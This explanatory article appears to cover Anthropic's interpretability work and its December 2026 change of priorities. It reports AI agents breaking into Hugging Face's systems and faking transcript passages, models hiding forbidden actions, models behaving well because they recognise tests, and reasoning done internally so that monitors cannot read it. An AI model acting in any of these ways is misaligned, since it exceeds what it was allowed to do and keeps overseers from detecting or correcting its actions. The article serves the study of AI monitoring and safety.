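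Lindsey says the interpretability team has put a lot of work into these investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The investigations have not settled every question. Anthropic and AISI published separate reports on the Mythos 5 incident on the same day in October. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. The team's steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 offers one way to compare these explanations, and its mixed result suggests that both could be partly right here too.

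Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists another report, from 9 October, on unintended actions during evaluations and during the company's internal use of Claude, so the problem is not limited to tests that outsiders built.

An investigation at OpenAI shows what evidence investigators have when they can't examine a model's internals. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had faked small passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out more convincing ones. It had no way to query the main model involved, and its 91-page report does not contain the words "interpretability" or "activation".

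Henry takes this as an argument for reading activations, which would be harder for a model to edit than a transcript. However, OpenAI said its ordinary monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That simpler tool would apparently have been enough to stop this attack. Reading activations would have been more useful afterwards, for checking whether the agents' own accounts were true.

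### The change of priorities in December 2026

Lindsey announced the team's new priorities on 3 December 2026, three days after Amodei's essay on the delay. The team now gives less weight to fully understanding neural networks and more to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

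One reason is that explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. The other reasons concern the models.

Most monitoring is black-box, meaning that people or other models read what a model writes, including its reasoning. This stops working if the model does its important thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly, has become more urgent.

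Outside Anthropic, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before, also warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. It added that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many of the newer techniques work, including white-box monitors.

Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that companies now need to investigate such incidents forensically, account for their root causes, and explain them publicly in a way people can follow. Public explanations matter more now that Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing, because the company has a financial interest in how people interpret these incidents.

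Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might learn to be honest in the kinds of conversation its training covered but still mislead people during a long programming task. Testers can't try every situation, so the team wants to predict from a model's internals how far the effects of training will spread. This basic research is still part of the plan, along with work that describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction.

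The plan therefore keeps some long-term science, but the attempt to list every component of a model, which was the most direct route to ruling out hidden problems, is no longer central. Researchers can find many problems without a complete list. But unless the team finds another way to establish that nothing is missing, it will not achieve the most ambitious aim of 2023, however good the monitors become.

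### Monitors that are not yet a primary defence

In 2024, the team could say only that some features might plausibly be useful for safety. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One difficulty is that a natural language autoencoder can invent details, such as a motive that the model doesn't have. Another is that serious incidents are rare. Anthropic's scan found four in about 481 million transcripts, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would have produced about 48,000 false alarms on the same set. Any monitor faces this problem, and a second check can remove many of the false alarms, as Claude's review did in the scan. But the second check has to be more accurate than the first, and a claim about an unspoken motive is difficult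 to verify by rereading the transcript.

When a monitor is the first line of defence, missing a dangerous action matters more than raising a false alarm. Researchers therefore need to know how many dangerous actions the monitor misses, but there are too few real examples to measure this well. They can use models with planted faults instead, as the team has done, though a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally.

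### How close Anthropic is to the target

"By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end of it, so the deadline is either a few weeks or about a year away. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that interpretability can reliably detect most problems. In the team's automated audit, an agent with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the planted objective in at most 15% of attempts. The audit covered one difficult task on one model, so this figure doesn't estimate the share of all problems that the tools can detect. Nobody has published such an estimate, which would require a list of the problems real models have.

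The results look better if interpretability is judged by whether it helps people find problems they would otherwise have missed or misunderstood. Anthropic's researchers used it to trace Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data, and to show that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. In both cases they already had a suspicious behaviour or a specific question to investigate, but the scan Amodei described would also have to work when nobody knows what to look for.

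The DeepMind team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. The incidents of 2026 were of this kind. Anthropic's new plan is aimed at these cases, but its horizon of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, so some of the work that could bring the company closer to its target may come after the deadline. Amodei's longer-term forecast of a reliable scan between 2030 and 2035 could still come true.
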